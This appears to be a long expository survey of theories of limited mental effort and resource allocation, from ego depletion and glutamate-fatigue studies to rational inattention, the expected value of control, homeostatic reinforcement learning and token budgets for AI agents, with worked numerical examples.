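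Some defenders think that depletion happens only to some people. In 2010 Veronika Job, Carol Dweck and Gregory Walton reported, from a study of 60 people, that it affected only those who believed their willpower was limited. Carruth, Ramos and Miyake (2023), in *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?*, considered that study's statistics unreliable and set out to repeat it. Vohs and colleagues measured the same belief and found that it made no difference to the effect. Only tiredness did, with a larger effect among people who said the first task had tired them. That analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that researchers should study tasks that tire people.

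A few minutes of self-control may be too short to show an effect. In *Prolonged exertion of self-control causes increased sleep-like frontal brain activity* (2024), people worked at demanding tasks for about 45 minutes and then behaved more aggressively towards others, in two separate samples. Parts of the frontal cortex also showed sleep-like activity while they were awake. This is good evidence that long use of self-control changes later behaviour, even on a task unlike the first. But sleep-like activity is a change in how brain tissue works, and it can happen without the tissue running out of anything. In sport, where researchers still use the older theory, Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2025) could pool only 12 studies in *How does ego depletion reduce sports performance in athletes?*. Such a small literature is vulnerable to the publication bias that probably inflated the 2010 estimate.

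### Effort as the price of doing something else

Even if performance does fall with use, the cause may not be a depleted resource. In *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance* (2013), Kurzban, Myers and two colleagues proposed that the feeling of effort signals the value of what a person gives up by staying on a task. Some mental processes, such as those that hold a plan in mind, are useful for many tasks but can serve only a few at once, so using them for one task means giving up what they could have achieved elsewhere. On this account, a person stops when something else looks more worthwhile.

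Suppose a student gains 5 units of value a minute from revising and could gain 3 from messaging friends. Revising feels effortful because it means giving up those 3 units, but it is still the better choice. After an hour there is less left to learn, so another minute of revision is worth only 2 units and the student switches to messaging. If the exam then counts for twice as much, a minute of revision is worth 4 units and the student goes back to it. The resource here is a flow, like Kahneman's capacity.

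This explains why better pay tends to improve performance even in exhausted people, which is a problem for the idea of an empty store. It also fits research, described in *Mental fatigue has psychological triggers* (Robison, 2025), suggesting that challenging goals can prevent mental fatigue. If effort simply drained a store, people who tried harder should tire sooner.

Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026), in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, find some support for the opportunity-cost model, since the value of the alternatives partly explains how tired and bored people say they are. But they doubt that it can explain why harder tasks feel worse. In the N-back task, people watch a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. Three-back feels more effortful than two-back, and some people will accept physical pain to avoid the hardest levels.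 Yet their best alternative, perhaps daydreaming, is worth the same in both cases. The model can explain the difference only if three-back leaves less capacity for daydreaming than two-back does. Otto and colleagues therefore suspect that "opportunity cost" is too loosely defined to be tested.

Wiehler and colleagues raise a different problem for the idea that fatigue is a signal that steers people towards better opportunities. Such a signal should lead people to activities they might enjoy, but in burnout and depression, fatigue keeps people from those activities.

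### Cognitive energetics and fading goals

In 2012, Arie Kruglanski and colleagues proposed cognitive energetics theory, in which mental resources are limited but people choose how much to invest. In the theory, a driving force promotes thinking and a restraining force opposes it. The maximum driving force is the importance of the goal multiplied by the mental resources available. The restraining force comes from the demands of the task, the pull of competing goals and a general inclination to save resources. People invest just enough to match the restraining force, or make no effort if they can't match it.

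In an example with invented numbers, someone with a goal of importance 0.8 and resources of 10 can muster a force of 8. If the restraining force is 6, they invest 6 and keep the rest in reserve. If hard work then cuts their resources to 7, they can muster only 5.6, so they give up. A bonus that raises the goal's importance to 0.9 increases the force they can muster to 6.3, and they start again even though their resources haven't recovered.

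Money restoring performance therefore doesn't refute a depletable store, since people could be running low and still have enough for something important. But a two-task experiment can't distinguish a drop in resources from a drop in the goal's importance. If the resources had stayed at 10 and the goal's importance had fallen to 0.56, the force would also have been 5.6, and the person would have given up at the same point. As with Freud's libido, telling these cases apart would take a separate measure of the resource.

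In some models of fatigue, only the value of the goal falls. Glenn Gunzelmann and colleagues built one in ACT-R in 2009 to explain the effects of sleep loss. ACT-R chooses an action about every 50 milliseconds, if the action's utility is above a threshold. Tiredness lowers the value of the goal and therefore the utility of every action that serves it. When no action reaches the threshold, the program does nothing for that cycle, and a run of these lapses produces a very slow response. In 2018 Bella Veksler and Gunzelmann found that the same mechanism could reproduce how people slow down during a 35-minute reaction-time test. The model has no store that empties, and its designers set the goal's value to fall over time at a rate that fits the data, so it doesn't explain why the value falls.

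Other models add up the fatigue from past effort. *Causal role of lateral prefrontal cortex in mental effort and fatigue* (Soutschek and Tobler, 2020) fitted one to people's decisions about whether to do more of a working-memory task for a reward. The study also used magnetic stimulation to disrupt part of the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in effortful thought. The disruption made people less willing to exert effort overall but reduced the fatigue that built up as they worked. The region therefore seems to help produce fatigue rather than only being affected by it, although the disrupted region may also have worked less hard and so had less to recover from.

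### A day of hard mental work

Wiehler and colleagues looked for a physical basis for mental fatigue. They had 40 people spend six and a quarter hours on memory and task-switching exercises, 24 on hard versions, such as three-back, and 16 on easy ones. After each short block, everyone chose between a smaller reward on easy terms and €50 on harder ones, such as a longer wait, more mental work or harder pedalling on an exercise bike. In three of the five sessions, a scanner measured chemicals in the lateral prefrontal cortex and, for comparison, in the visual cortex.

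The hard work had no special effect on the usual measures. Performance declined slightly over the day and reported fatigue increased, each by a similar amount in both groups. But only people in the hard group moved towards the easier terms in their choices. Their pupils also widened less while they were choosing, a sign that they were putting less effort into the decision.

The shift affected choices about waiting, mental effort and physical effort, but not gambles, where the drawback was a lower chance of winning. This partly supports the idea of a limit that tasks share, since a day of letter tasks on a screen made people less willing to pedal. Wiehler and colleagues argue that waiting and both kinds of effort require control over automatic impulses, and that this control had become more demanding. On this view, people kept doing well at the letter tasks because correct answers earned them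 money.

By the end of the day, the hard group had more glutamate in the prefrontal cortex than the easy group, but not in the visual cortex. Glutamate is the brain's main excitatory messenger, and too much of it outside the cells can be toxic. Wiehler and colleagues suggest that it builds up with use, and that the brain makes further control harder to limit the build-up. Work would then add to a substance that rest clears, rather than drain a resource that rest restores. The build-up would also be local to one region, unlike a shortage of blood sugar.

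The study has several weak points. Wiehler and colleagues had expected glutamate to rise in the hard group, but it stayed fairly level there and fell in the easy group. They suggest that everyone started high because the scanner was unfamiliar. As expected, glutamate and the related chemical glutamine diffused more freely in the hard group as the day went on, which could mean that more of them had moved outside the cells. People with a larger increase in diffusion also showed a larger shift in their choices (a correlation of 0.43), but the correlation with the amount of glutamate was not significant. Wiehler and colleagues accept that these results don't show that glutamate causes fatigue.

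Möller (2022), in *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance*, argues that the reported difference in glutamate is impossibly large. The groups differed by about 10%, or roughly 1 millimole per litre of brain tissue. The space outside the cells makes up about a fifth of the tissue, so if all the extra glutamate were there, its concentration would be 5 millimoles per litre, about a hundred times the level that kills nerve cells within minutes. Even if every synapse released its glutamate at once, the total that the scanner detects would rise by only 0.15%.

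Möller thinks the scans more likely reflect glutamate's part in the cells' energy supply. The easy group may have become so used to the tasks that they did them almost automatically and needed less energy. Möller's objection applies to the toxic build-up, not to the change in people's choices. It is also compatible with the alternative that Wiehler and colleagues had considered, in which control uses up some local resource.

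Later work has repeated the result about choices more clearly than the one about glutamate. In *The Neurobiology of Cognitive Fatigue and Its Influence on Effort-Based Choice*, people chose how much effort to make for a reward before and after tiring mental work, and once tired, they more often passed up larger rewards that required more effort. Neuroscience News' *Brain Fatigue* (2025) adds that the right insula and part of the prefrontal cortex became more active as fatigue grew, and that higher pay still kept people going. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Feeling Mental Exhaustion?* (2025) suggests that the two regions may work together to signal fatigue. The researchers measured brain activity, not chemistry, so they can't say what the regions were responding to.

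*Neurometabolic predictors of mental effort in the frontal cortex* (2025) did measure brain chemistry, with a stronger scanner and in a different part of the frontal cortex. People with more lactate and aspartate there were more averse to mental effort. People with middling glutamate levels made more effort than those with low or high levels. These results link metabolism to motivation, but because they come from comparing different people, they don't show that work changes anyone's glutamate, which the build-up hypothesis requires.

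Recovery may offer a better test. If fatigue only reflected the value of the alternatives, it should lift as soon as the person was free to do something else, whereas a depleted resource would take time to refill. *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery*, a review from September 2026, describes a study in which brain activity took several minutes to return to its earlier pattern after a memory task, and longer after a harder one. Work therefore seems to have a physical effect that outlasts the task, though brain activity is not a measure of fuel or waste.

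## Deriving the allocation from utility, 2003 to 2026

Most of the models described so far start from a rule for dividing the resource, such as giving everything to the strongest drive. Economists usually start instead from what the agent values and how much of the resource it has, then calculate the best division. An agent that divides its resource among its goals in this way also maximises utility.

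### Equal returns at the margin

Suppose that goal i produces a utility of U_i(e_i) when it receives e_i units of the resource. The agent wants to maximise

U₁(e₁) + U₂(e₂) + … + Uₙ(eₙ)

while the shares add up to at most E and none is below zero. If one more unit would add 4 to the first goal and 1 to the second, the agent gains about 3 by moving a unit from the second to the first. It can keep making such moves until none of them helps. If each extra unit adds less than the one before, the best division satisfies two conditions:

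U_i′(e_i) = λ for every goal that receives something

U_i′(0) ≤ λ for every goal that receives nothing

Here U_i′ is the marginal return (the gain per extra unit), and λ is the shadow price (the value of one more unit of budget).

An agent has a budget of 10 and three goals with weights of 5, 3 and 2. If returns are logarithmic, goal i produces w_i ln(e_i), where w_i is its weight, and its marginal return is w_i / e_i. Setting this equal to λ gives e_i = w_i / λ. The shares add up to 10/λ, which must equal the budget of 10, so λ is 1 and the shares are 5, 3 and 2.

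If returns are linear, goal i produces w_i × e_i. Each unit of energy produces 5 in the first goal, 3 in the second and 2 in the third, so the agent gives all ten units to the first. This produces 50, while shares of 5, 3 and 2 would produce 38. If returns follow a square root, the best allocation falls between these two.

| Utility from goal i | Best shares | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|
| w_i ln(e_i) | 5, 3, 2 | 1 |
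| w_i √e_i | 6.58, 2.37, 1.05 | 0.97 |
| w_i e_i | 10, 0, 0 | 5 |

Maximising utility can therefore lead to either proportional sharing or winner-take-all, depending on the returns. An agent's use of either rule doesn't alone show whether it maximises utility.

Raising one goal's weight also reduces the other goals' shares. If the third goal's weight rises from 2 to 5 in the logarithmic case, the first goal's share falls from 5 to about 3.8, although the agent values that goal as much as before. The shadow price has risen to 1.3, so each unit allocated to the first goal must now yield a higher return.

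The equal-return rule can fail badly when returns increase, as with a bridge that is useless until it is nearly finished. If each goal produces w_i × e_i², marginal returns are equal at shares of about 1.9, 3.2 and 4.8, but the total is only 97, compared with 500 from giving everything to the first goal.

### A limit measured in bits

Christopher Sims, an American economist, applied this way of thinking to information. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) assumed that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity. The capacity is in bits, the unit of Claude Shannon's information theory. A signal Y about a quantity X carries

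information = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X beforehand and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty left afterwards. Learning the result of a fair coin toss takes one bit.

Suppose a shopkeeper has to keep track of her costs and a rival's price. Her errors about each follow a bell curve, with a variance of 16 for the costs and 4 for the price, and her loss equals the total variance that remains. Each bit she uses on a quantity cuts its variance to a quarter. With three bits, she does best to use two on the costs and one on the price, which leaves a variance of 1 for each and a total loss of 2. An even split would leave a loss of 2.5. With only one bit, she should use it on the costs and ignore the price.

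She will then keep her price the same when the rival's changes, even if relabelling the shelves costs her nothing. Sims wanted to explain this kind of behaviour. As Engh (2026) recounts, he argued that economic variables may be slow to change because people have a limited capacity to process information, even when they choose as well as they can. Jung, Kim and colleagues showed in *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Decision Problems* that the same limit can lead people to choose from a few fixed actions and persist with them from one occasion to the next, like a shop that moves between two or three standard prices.

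Later economists extended the theory to choices among a finite set of options. They often replace the fixed capacity with a price, λ, for each unit of information. This price can stand for what the person's attention would be worth in other tasks, so it is a shadow price. The best policy is then random:

P(a | s) = P(a) · e^(u(a,s)/λ) / Σ P(b) · e^(u(b,s)/λ)

P(a | s) is the chance of choosing option a when the true situation is s, P(a) is how often the person chooses a overall, and u(a,s) is the utility of a in that situation. The sum runs over all options b. Suppose two options are equally likely to be right, and the right one is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. At λ = 0.5 the person chooses correctly 88% of the time, and at λ = 2 only 62% of the time. The person is still maximising when they make these mistakes, because avoiding them would take more attention than it is worth.

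Bits are a flow, and a bit used for one quantity is not available for another. It is less clear whether human attention has a limit of this kind. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz's *The Economics of Attention* (2023) describes a 1957 study in which people who heard two passages of prose at once, one in each ear, could follow only one, but had little trouble with a single passage at double speed. The amount of speech per minute was about the same, so the number of separate streams seems to matter more than the total rate. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz conclude that attention has a series of limits at different stages of processing, though they think economists can often treat it as one resource.

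They also describe an experiment by Kahneman that fits the logic of the best division. People did two tasks at once and earned money for either only if they performed the main one perfectly. They gave the main task all the capacity it needed and used whatever was left, from second to second, on the other.

### How fast to work

An animal also has to divide its time, and it can save time by working faster. Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, modelled a rat that presses a lever for food. It chooses both what to do and how long to take over it, τ. Working fast is tiring, so the action has a vigour cost of C/τ. Working slowly delays everything else. If the rat earns an average of R per second, taking τ seconds costs it Rτ in forgone reward. The total is

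cost = C/τ + Rτ

This is lowest where its slope, −C/τ² + R, is zero, which gives

best τ = √(C/R)

With C = 4 and R = 1, the rat should take 2 seconds, for a total cost of 4. Taking 1 second or 4 seconds would cost 5. If the rat becomes hungrier and food is worth four times as much, R rises to about 4 and the best time falls to 1 second. (The formula applies when reward depends on the number of presses. When it also depends on the time since the last reward, the calculation is harder, but a higher R still means faster work.)

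R is the value of a second of the rat's time, whatever the rat is doing. A hungry rat should therefore groom itself faster too, because grooming keeps it away from the lever. Niv and colleagues use this to explain why hungry animals act more energetically even when their actions have nothing to do with food. Hull had explained such effects with a general drive that amplifies every response. The newer account has no such drive and derives the effect from the value of time.

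Niv and colleagues suggest that the background level of dopamine in part of the brain represents R. When they lowered this signal by 60% in their simulation, the simulated rats pressed less, especially when each pellet took many presses. Real rats with depleted dopamine show the same pattern. In the model, depletion slows every press, but this has little effect on the number of presses when each one earns a pellet, because the rat then spends most of the session eating.

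The signal can immediately change how hard a rat works, but not which action it chooses. A rat that habitually presses for food and then becomes thirsty has to learn from new experience which action brings water. A full maximiser that knew where the water was would switch at once.

*Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) tested the idea in healthy people with two tasks involving choices about effort. It reports that dopamine changed how vigorously people responded, whatever the opportunity cost. This is evidence against dopamine's proposed role, but the derivation of the best speed doesn't depend on which chemical carries the signal.

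The same reasoning might apply to mental effort. Careful thought takes time, and time is worth more when rewards are plentiful, so people should think less carefully then. In 2019 Ross Otto and Nathaniel Daw reported that they do. Spronkers, Koolschijn and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting the contribution of recent reward versus recent performance history*, repeated one of Otto and Daw's experiments with 68 people. Participants pressed a left or right button according to the colour of a circle. On a quarter of trials, the circle appeared on the opposite side from the correct button, so they had to resist pressing the nearer one. Before each trial, they saw how many points a correct answer would earn, from 1 to 100.

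People were again less accurate, but no faster or slower, when they had recently been earning more. But recent accuracy predicted their performance better than recent earnings did, though the two are hard to separate because only correct answers earned points. The points at stake on a trial made no difference to speed or accuracy. If people were weighing the value of their time against the value of a correct answer, they should have taken more care on a trial worth 100 points than on one worth 1.

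### The expected value of control

In *The expected value of control*, Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013) applied the same kind of cost-benefit analysis to mental effort. They use "control" to mean what a person needs to pursue a goal despite distraction or a strong habit. The standard example is the Stroop task, in which people see a word such as "green" printed in red and have to name the colour of the ink. This takes control because reading is automatic and they have to hold it back.

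On this theory the brain chooses a control signal, which has an identity (name the ink colour) and an intensity (how strongly to favour that task over reading). The value of a signal is

EVC(signal, state) = Σ Pr(outcome | signal, state) · Value(outcome) − Cost(signal)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, such as a correct answer or an error. The value of an outcome includes its immediate reward and the discounted gain the person can expect from choosing good signals afterwards. The cost rises with the signal's intensity. The brain chooses the signal with the highest total.

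Here is an example with invented numbers, in which an error is worth nothing:

| Intensity | Cost | Chance of a correct answer | EVC if it earns 4 | EVC if it earns 10 | Chance in a harder version | EVC if it earns 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 2.0 | 5.0 | 30% | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | **2.5** | 7.0 | 45% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 90% | 2.1 | **7.5** | 65% | 5.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 0.8 | 6.5 | 85% | **5.5** |

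Raising the reward from 4 to 10 raises the best intensity from 1 to 2, and also making the task harder raises it to 3. If the harder task earned only 4, the best intensity would be 1 again, so difficulty increases effort only when the reward is large enough.

The theory includes a penalty for exerting control but no limit on the total. When a person is doing two tasks and one becomes more valuable, a fixed limit would raise the marginal value of control, and the other task would receive less. With a fixed penalty per unit instead, the person exerts more control in total and the other task receives as much as before. Kahneman's theory lies between these two cases, because the supply of capacity grows with demand but falls short of it.

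Shenhav and colleagues argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner side of the frontal lobes, makes this calculation. They cite a brain-imaging study in which the region's activity rose with both the money on offer and the difficulty of the task. They also cite patients who had surgery on the region. Before the operation, the patients responded faster to a conflicting trial if the previous trial had also been conflicting, as if they had increased their control. After it, this adjustment disappeared. The surgical results are better evidence than the imaging, since many parts of the brain become active when a task is hard or well paid.

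In the two behavioural studies in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, participants performed best when they expected a large reward and believed that trying harder would affect whether they got it. The formula predicts this, because control takes effort, which is wasted if it doesn't change the outcome. People also respond faster when good performance earns a reward, and more slowly and carefully when errors bring a penalty. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment*, from 2025, treats both patterns as ways of maximising the expected rate of reward. It is harder to explain why Spronkers and colleagues' participants ignored the stakes. Perhaps people don't adjust their control much when the stakes change every few seconds.

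The formula also doesn't explain why control has a cost. Shenhav and colleagues cite evidence that people put off goals or give up rewards to avoid control, but this shows only that people treat it as costly.

### Saving energy for later

Thomas Christie and Paul Schrater propose in *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* that effort may have no cost of its own. People may avoid it to save energy for later, as a marathon runner does by not sprinting at the start.

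Energy is now divided over time instead of among goals. Suppose someone has ten units of energy for two hours of work, and performance in each hour is the square root of the energy spent. Spending 9 units in the first hour and 1 in the second gives a total performance of 3 + 1 = 4, while spending 5 in each gives about 4.5. Someone who watched only the first hour of the even split would see the person holding back, and might conclude that they disliked the work.

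Christie and Schrater suggest that the stock is glycogen, a stored form of glucose, in astrocytes, the cells that support neurones. Glycogen supplies only an estimated 1 to 6% of the energy the brain normally uses. But when researchers stimulated a mouse's optic nerve without glucose, the nerve kept responding for up to 20 minutes while its glycogen steadily fell. Such a store could run low during hard thinking without much change in blood sugar, which avoids one of the objections to the older glucose theory.

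Their model has a large tank for the astrocytes and a small one for the neurones, joined by a pipe. Blood feeds both. At each step, the agent chooses how much energy to request, and a request produces less when the neurones' tank is low. The agent minimises

λu − performance

added up over the steps it looks ahead, where u is the size of the request. In this formula λ is the intrinsic cost of effort, which Christie and Schrater can set to zero.

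In one simulation, agents worked for 100 steps. Agents that looked only one step ahead drew heavily on the store at first and could then sustain only a lower level of performance. Those that planned to the end held back early and did better overall, even with no intrinsic cost (λ = 0). In a second simulation, also without an intrinsic cost, the agent could earn rewards in separate periods with rests between them. It performed worse in the second period than in the first because the store had only partly refilled.

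Christie and Schrater take fatigue to be a warning that the brain's energy reserve will run out at the current rate of use. That would explain why a large enough reward can get a tired person going again. Their second simulation matches the classic two-task experiments on willpower, but later replications found almost no drop in performance on the second task. Those experiments are also too short to test the model well, since it covers periods of about 20 minutes to several hours. As a better test, Christie and Schrater propose keeping a person's blood sugar high so that the brain doesn't need its reserve. If people still avoided mental effort, effort would be aversive in itself.

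### A motivation value in ACT-R

Both models assume that an agent can find the best level of effort, but they leave out the steps by which a mind would find it. In *A Model of Motivation and Effort Allocation in the ACT-R Cognitive Architecture*, Yang and Stocco built a program that learns this level by trial and error. They attach a number, M, to the program's current goal. When the program reaches the goal, it credits each action that led there with a reward of M minus the seconds since that action. M can therefore be read as the value of the goal or as the longest time the program will spend on it.

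Each action's utility, U, then moves part of the way towards the reward it received, R:

new U = U + α(R − U), plus noise

Suppose M is 8 and the program reaches the goal three seconds after an action whose utility was 2. The action receives a reward of 8 − 3 = 5. With a learning rate, α, of 0.2, its utility rises to 2.6. Actions that take too long or rarely succeed end up with low utilities, and the program stops choosing them.

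Yang and Stocco first gave the program ten abstract actions, numbered from least to most effort. The cost of an action rose ever more steeply with effort, and the chance of reward followed an S-shaped curve. The program chose action 7 most often at medium difficulty, 9 when the task was harder, and 6 when it was easier. It also chose more effortful actions when the payoff was larger. The expected value of control theory predicts this pattern, but Yang and Stocco had chosen the curves to match that theory. The result therefore shows that simple learning can find the best level of effort, but does not show whether people's effort costs follow the same curve.

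Their other model performs a task like the one Spronkers and colleagues used, in which the position of a stimulus can conflict with the correct response. Before responding, the model can check its answer and try again if the answer is wrong. It averaged 0.54 checks when M was below 2.5, and 1.01 when M was 7.5 or more. Like people, it was slower and less accurate on conflicting trials and slowed down after making an error. An earlier version of the model could not reproduce this slowing after errors under any settings. *Allocating Mental Effort in Cognitive Tasks* (2023), the journal version, uses the same mechanism.

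The scarce resource is time, and M sets how much time a goal is worth. The program doesn't divide M among goals, because M has no fixed total and the program pursues only one goal at a time in these tests.

### The cost of working out the allocation

Working out an allocation uses up some of the resource, as Wojtowicz and Loewenstein pointed out about attention. In the earlier logarithmic example, with a budget of 10 and weights of 5, 3 and 2, the best division has a total utility of 12.73, and an even split has 12.04. If working out the best division uses one unit, the agent has only 9 left to divide, and its utility falls to 11.68, which is lower than if it had split the full budget evenly without calculating. The calculation is worthwhile here only if it uses less than about 0.67 units.

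To know that, however, the agent would have to compare the two totals, which also takes resources. It could first work out whether the comparison is worth making, but the same question would arise about that calculation. Because of this regress problem, the agent has to act at some point without having worked out whether more thought would be worthwhile.

*Phantom controllers* raises a related problem with a model in which people lower their standard of evidence when two options are close in value. To know that the options are close, people would already need to know the values they are trying to find out, and then they would have nothing left to decide. The model also implies that people choose faster when a choice is difficult, all else being equal, but nearly all experiments find the opposite.

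One reply is that the agent doesn't have to do the optimising. In resource-rational analysis, a researcher adds penalties for thinking to a decision problem, such as a small penalty for each piece of information used, and works out which strategy does best overall. People may use that strategy because evolution or experience gave it to them. Wojtowicz and Loewenstein list work of this kind on how people plan, where they look, and why their estimates stay too close to a number they have just seen. If each adjustment away from that number takes time, stopping early can be the best strategy even though the estimate is biased.

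This ends the regress for the person, because the researcher does the calculation. But it also makes the theory easier to fit to any result, because a researcher who is free to choose the costs can make many strategies come out as the best. The costs therefore need to be measured separately or carried over from one task to another. The theory applies best to familiar situations, where evolution or practice has had time to find a good strategy.

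Another reply is that agents rely on learned signals that take little computation. If the agent in the example has learned that a unit is usually worth 1, it can give each goal more until the return from another unit falls to 1, without comparing all the possible divisions. Wojtowicz and Loewenstein note that shoppers do something similar when they compare a purchase with what money is generally worth to them, instead of with everything else they could buy. In Niv and colleagues' model, the average reward rate serves the same purpose. In Shenhav and colleagues' theory, conflict between two possible responses can signal that a task needs more control, often before the person makes an error.

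Such signals can be wrong when circumstances change. If the agent's budget fell from 10 to 5 and it still used a price of 1, the allocations to its goals would add up to twice its budget. Until it learned the new price of 2, it might serve whichever goal came first. An agent that allocates by a learned price therefore maximises utility only approximately, and only in conditions like those in which it learned the price.

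### Computation budgets for AI agents

AI agents built on language models face a version of this problem because they can vary how much computation they use before acting. Much of this computation produces reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes while working towards an answer. Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that such an agent has to decide both what to do and how much computation, money, risk and human attention to spend on deciding.

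Foster distinguishes a limit from a budget. An operating system sets a limit on an ordinary program from outside, whatever the program is for, and stops the program if it goes over. An agent reasons about its budget, so it can spend more on a valuable goal and simplify its approach when little is left. Foster gives the example of an agent that monitors a company's cloud servers without reasoning about a budget. It notices a fault, rents more machines and runs paid diagnostic tools, and nobody sees the cost until the agent has gone over budget. Foster therefore wants systems that predict spending and step in before the overspending happens. The paper is a conceptual argument and reports no measurements of how well agents do this.

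The derivation at the start of this section closely fits a token budget. Suppose an agent has 10,000 tokens for two problems. It has a 90% chance of solving the easy one after 2,000 tokens, and more tokens don't help. Its chance of solving the hard one starts at zero and rises by 5 percentage points with every 1,000 tokens. The agent can expect to solve 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15 problems if it splits the tokens evenly, and 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 if it gives 2,000 to the easy problem and 8,000 to the hard one.

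The hard problem gets four times as many tokens, but it doesn't matter more to the agent. Even if solving it were worth a tenth as much, it should still get the 8,000 tokens, because they wouldn't help with the easy one. In Maes's network or Freud's account of libido, a goal with a larger share motivates the agent more strongly. Here the share mostly reflects where more computation helps, and the value of each problem is a separate number.

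A budget like this is computational. It would become motivational if the shares themselves determined which goals the agent pursued. This would happen, for example, if a goal that had used up its tokens stopped influencing the agent's actions, even when the tokens left for other goals would do more good if spent on it. A designer might want this to keep one goal from dominating the others, but the agent would then sometimes pass up the option with the highest expected utility.

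## Bodily needs and precision budgets, 2011 to 2026

In Niv and colleagues' model, a rat presses a lever because food is rewarding, but the model doesn't explain why food is rewarding, or why it is more rewarding before a meal than after one. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, has the same gap, because the program's designer decides what counts as a reward. Physiologists could describe homeostasis, the process by which animals keep internal variables such as temperature and blood sugar near set levels. But in their models, a shortage simply triggered a correction such as eating, with no account of how an animal learns where to find food.

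Keramati and Gutkin (2011) joined the two theories in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, and developed the result in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). They define an animal's drive, D, as the distance between its internal state and its set levels:

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of variable i, hᵢ* is its set level, and n and m control the shape of the function. When both are 2, D is the ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

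reward = D before − D after

Suppose an animal is 6 units short of food and 8 units short of water. With n and m both 2, its drive is √(36 + 64) = 10. Eating 6 units of food lowers the drive to 8, for a reward of 2. Drinking 6 units of water lowers it to about 6.3, for a reward of about 3.7, so the animal does better to drink. If it were not thirsty, eating the same amount would lower its drive from 6 to 0, for a reward of 6, so thirst makes eating less rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments with the same pattern, in which hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

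The animal weighs food and water on one scale, as in the argument that animals should value every act by its effect on fitness, but neither need uses up anything the other could have had. They can look like goals competing for a budget when the model uses straight-line distance. In the example, the first tiny amount of food earns 0.6 per unit and the first tiny amount of water earns 0.8. The squares of these two rates always add up to 1, so one can rise only if the other falls. That fixed total comes from the distance formula, since the animal has no stock or flow to divide. Keramati and Gutkin prefer to make n larger than m, so that a meal is worth more to a hungrier animal even when food is its only need. With n = 4 and m = 2, doubling both deficits doubles both rates, and the fixed total disappears.

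The theory also covers water or food that goes straight into the stomach, which is hard to explain with Lorenz's tank model. Keramati and Gutkin assume that an animal estimates an outcome's reward from its taste, while its internal state depends on what its body receives. In a 1969 experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered it to the stomach. When other animals received water by both routes, they stopped after the same total amount, regardless of how much came by each route. In the model, water delivered to the stomach reduces thirst but doesn't reinforce pecking, because the animal can't taste it.

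### When seeking reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin proved that the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps deviations from the set levels smallest, provided that the animal discounts the future, giving less weight to later rewards. Here are two routes from a drive of 10 back to zero. In the discounted columns, each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

| Route | Drive over time | Rewards | Total reward, undiscounted | Total reward, discounted | Total drive, discounted |
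|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10, 4, 2, 0 | 6, 2, 2 | 10 | 9.42 | 5.8 |
| Detour | 10, 12, 6, 0 | −2, 6, 6 | 10 | 8.26 | 17.4 |

Without discounting, both routes earn 10, because the animal gets back every loss when the drive falls again. It would have no reason to avoid the detour, however large the deviation became. With a discount factor γ below 1,

total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

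For the direct route, this is 10 − 0.1 × 5.8 = 9.42. The starting drive is fixed, so more reward always means less deviation. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this explains why animals discount at all.

The proof compares routes that end at the set levels, and "stable" means that the deviations from those levels add up to a small sum. Keeping the sum small isn't quite the same as staying alive, because a short deviation that kills the animal can add less to it than a long, mild one.

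A temporary departure from its normal state can help an animal. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of fever, in which an infected animal lets its temperature rise and so gets rid of the infection sooner. An animal can also act before it has any deficit. In one experiment, rats received a cue each day and then alcohol, which cools the body. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learns the same response, because warming up at the cue keeps the later deviation from normal small.

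In Keramati and Gutkin's model, an agent maximises expected utility, with utilities that depend on the state of its body. They assumed that the agent knows that state exactly, and suggested modelling noisy internal signals as a next step. If the signals are unreliable and the agent can't check them all equally well, it has a limited capacity for checking to divide among them.

### Beliefs, preferences and precision

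Active inference, a theory developed by Karl Friston and others, handles sensing and acting together. (Some of its supporters also present it as a general theory of agency.) The agent has beliefs, in the form of probabilities, about things it can't observe directly, such as how much water its body holds. It also has preferred observations, such as a signal that it has plenty of water. It revises its beliefs to fit what it observes, and picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy. In the version that Grimbly and colleagues used in October 2026, this amounts to picking the plan with the highest value of

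expected utility + expected information gain

where the utility of an observation is how strongly the agent prefers it. Suppose walking to a known pool has an expected utility of −1.0 and would teach the agent nothing, while searching an unknown corner has an expected utility of −1.5 and an information gain of 0.7. The totals are −1.0 and −0.8, so the agent searches the corner. A pure maximiser of the same utilities would go to the corner only if what it learned there was likely to be useful later.

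Keramati and Gutkin saw a link between their theory and Friston's, in which organisms avoid improbable states. If a species is rarely in states far from its set levels, the drive in a state can be read as a measure of how improbable that state is.

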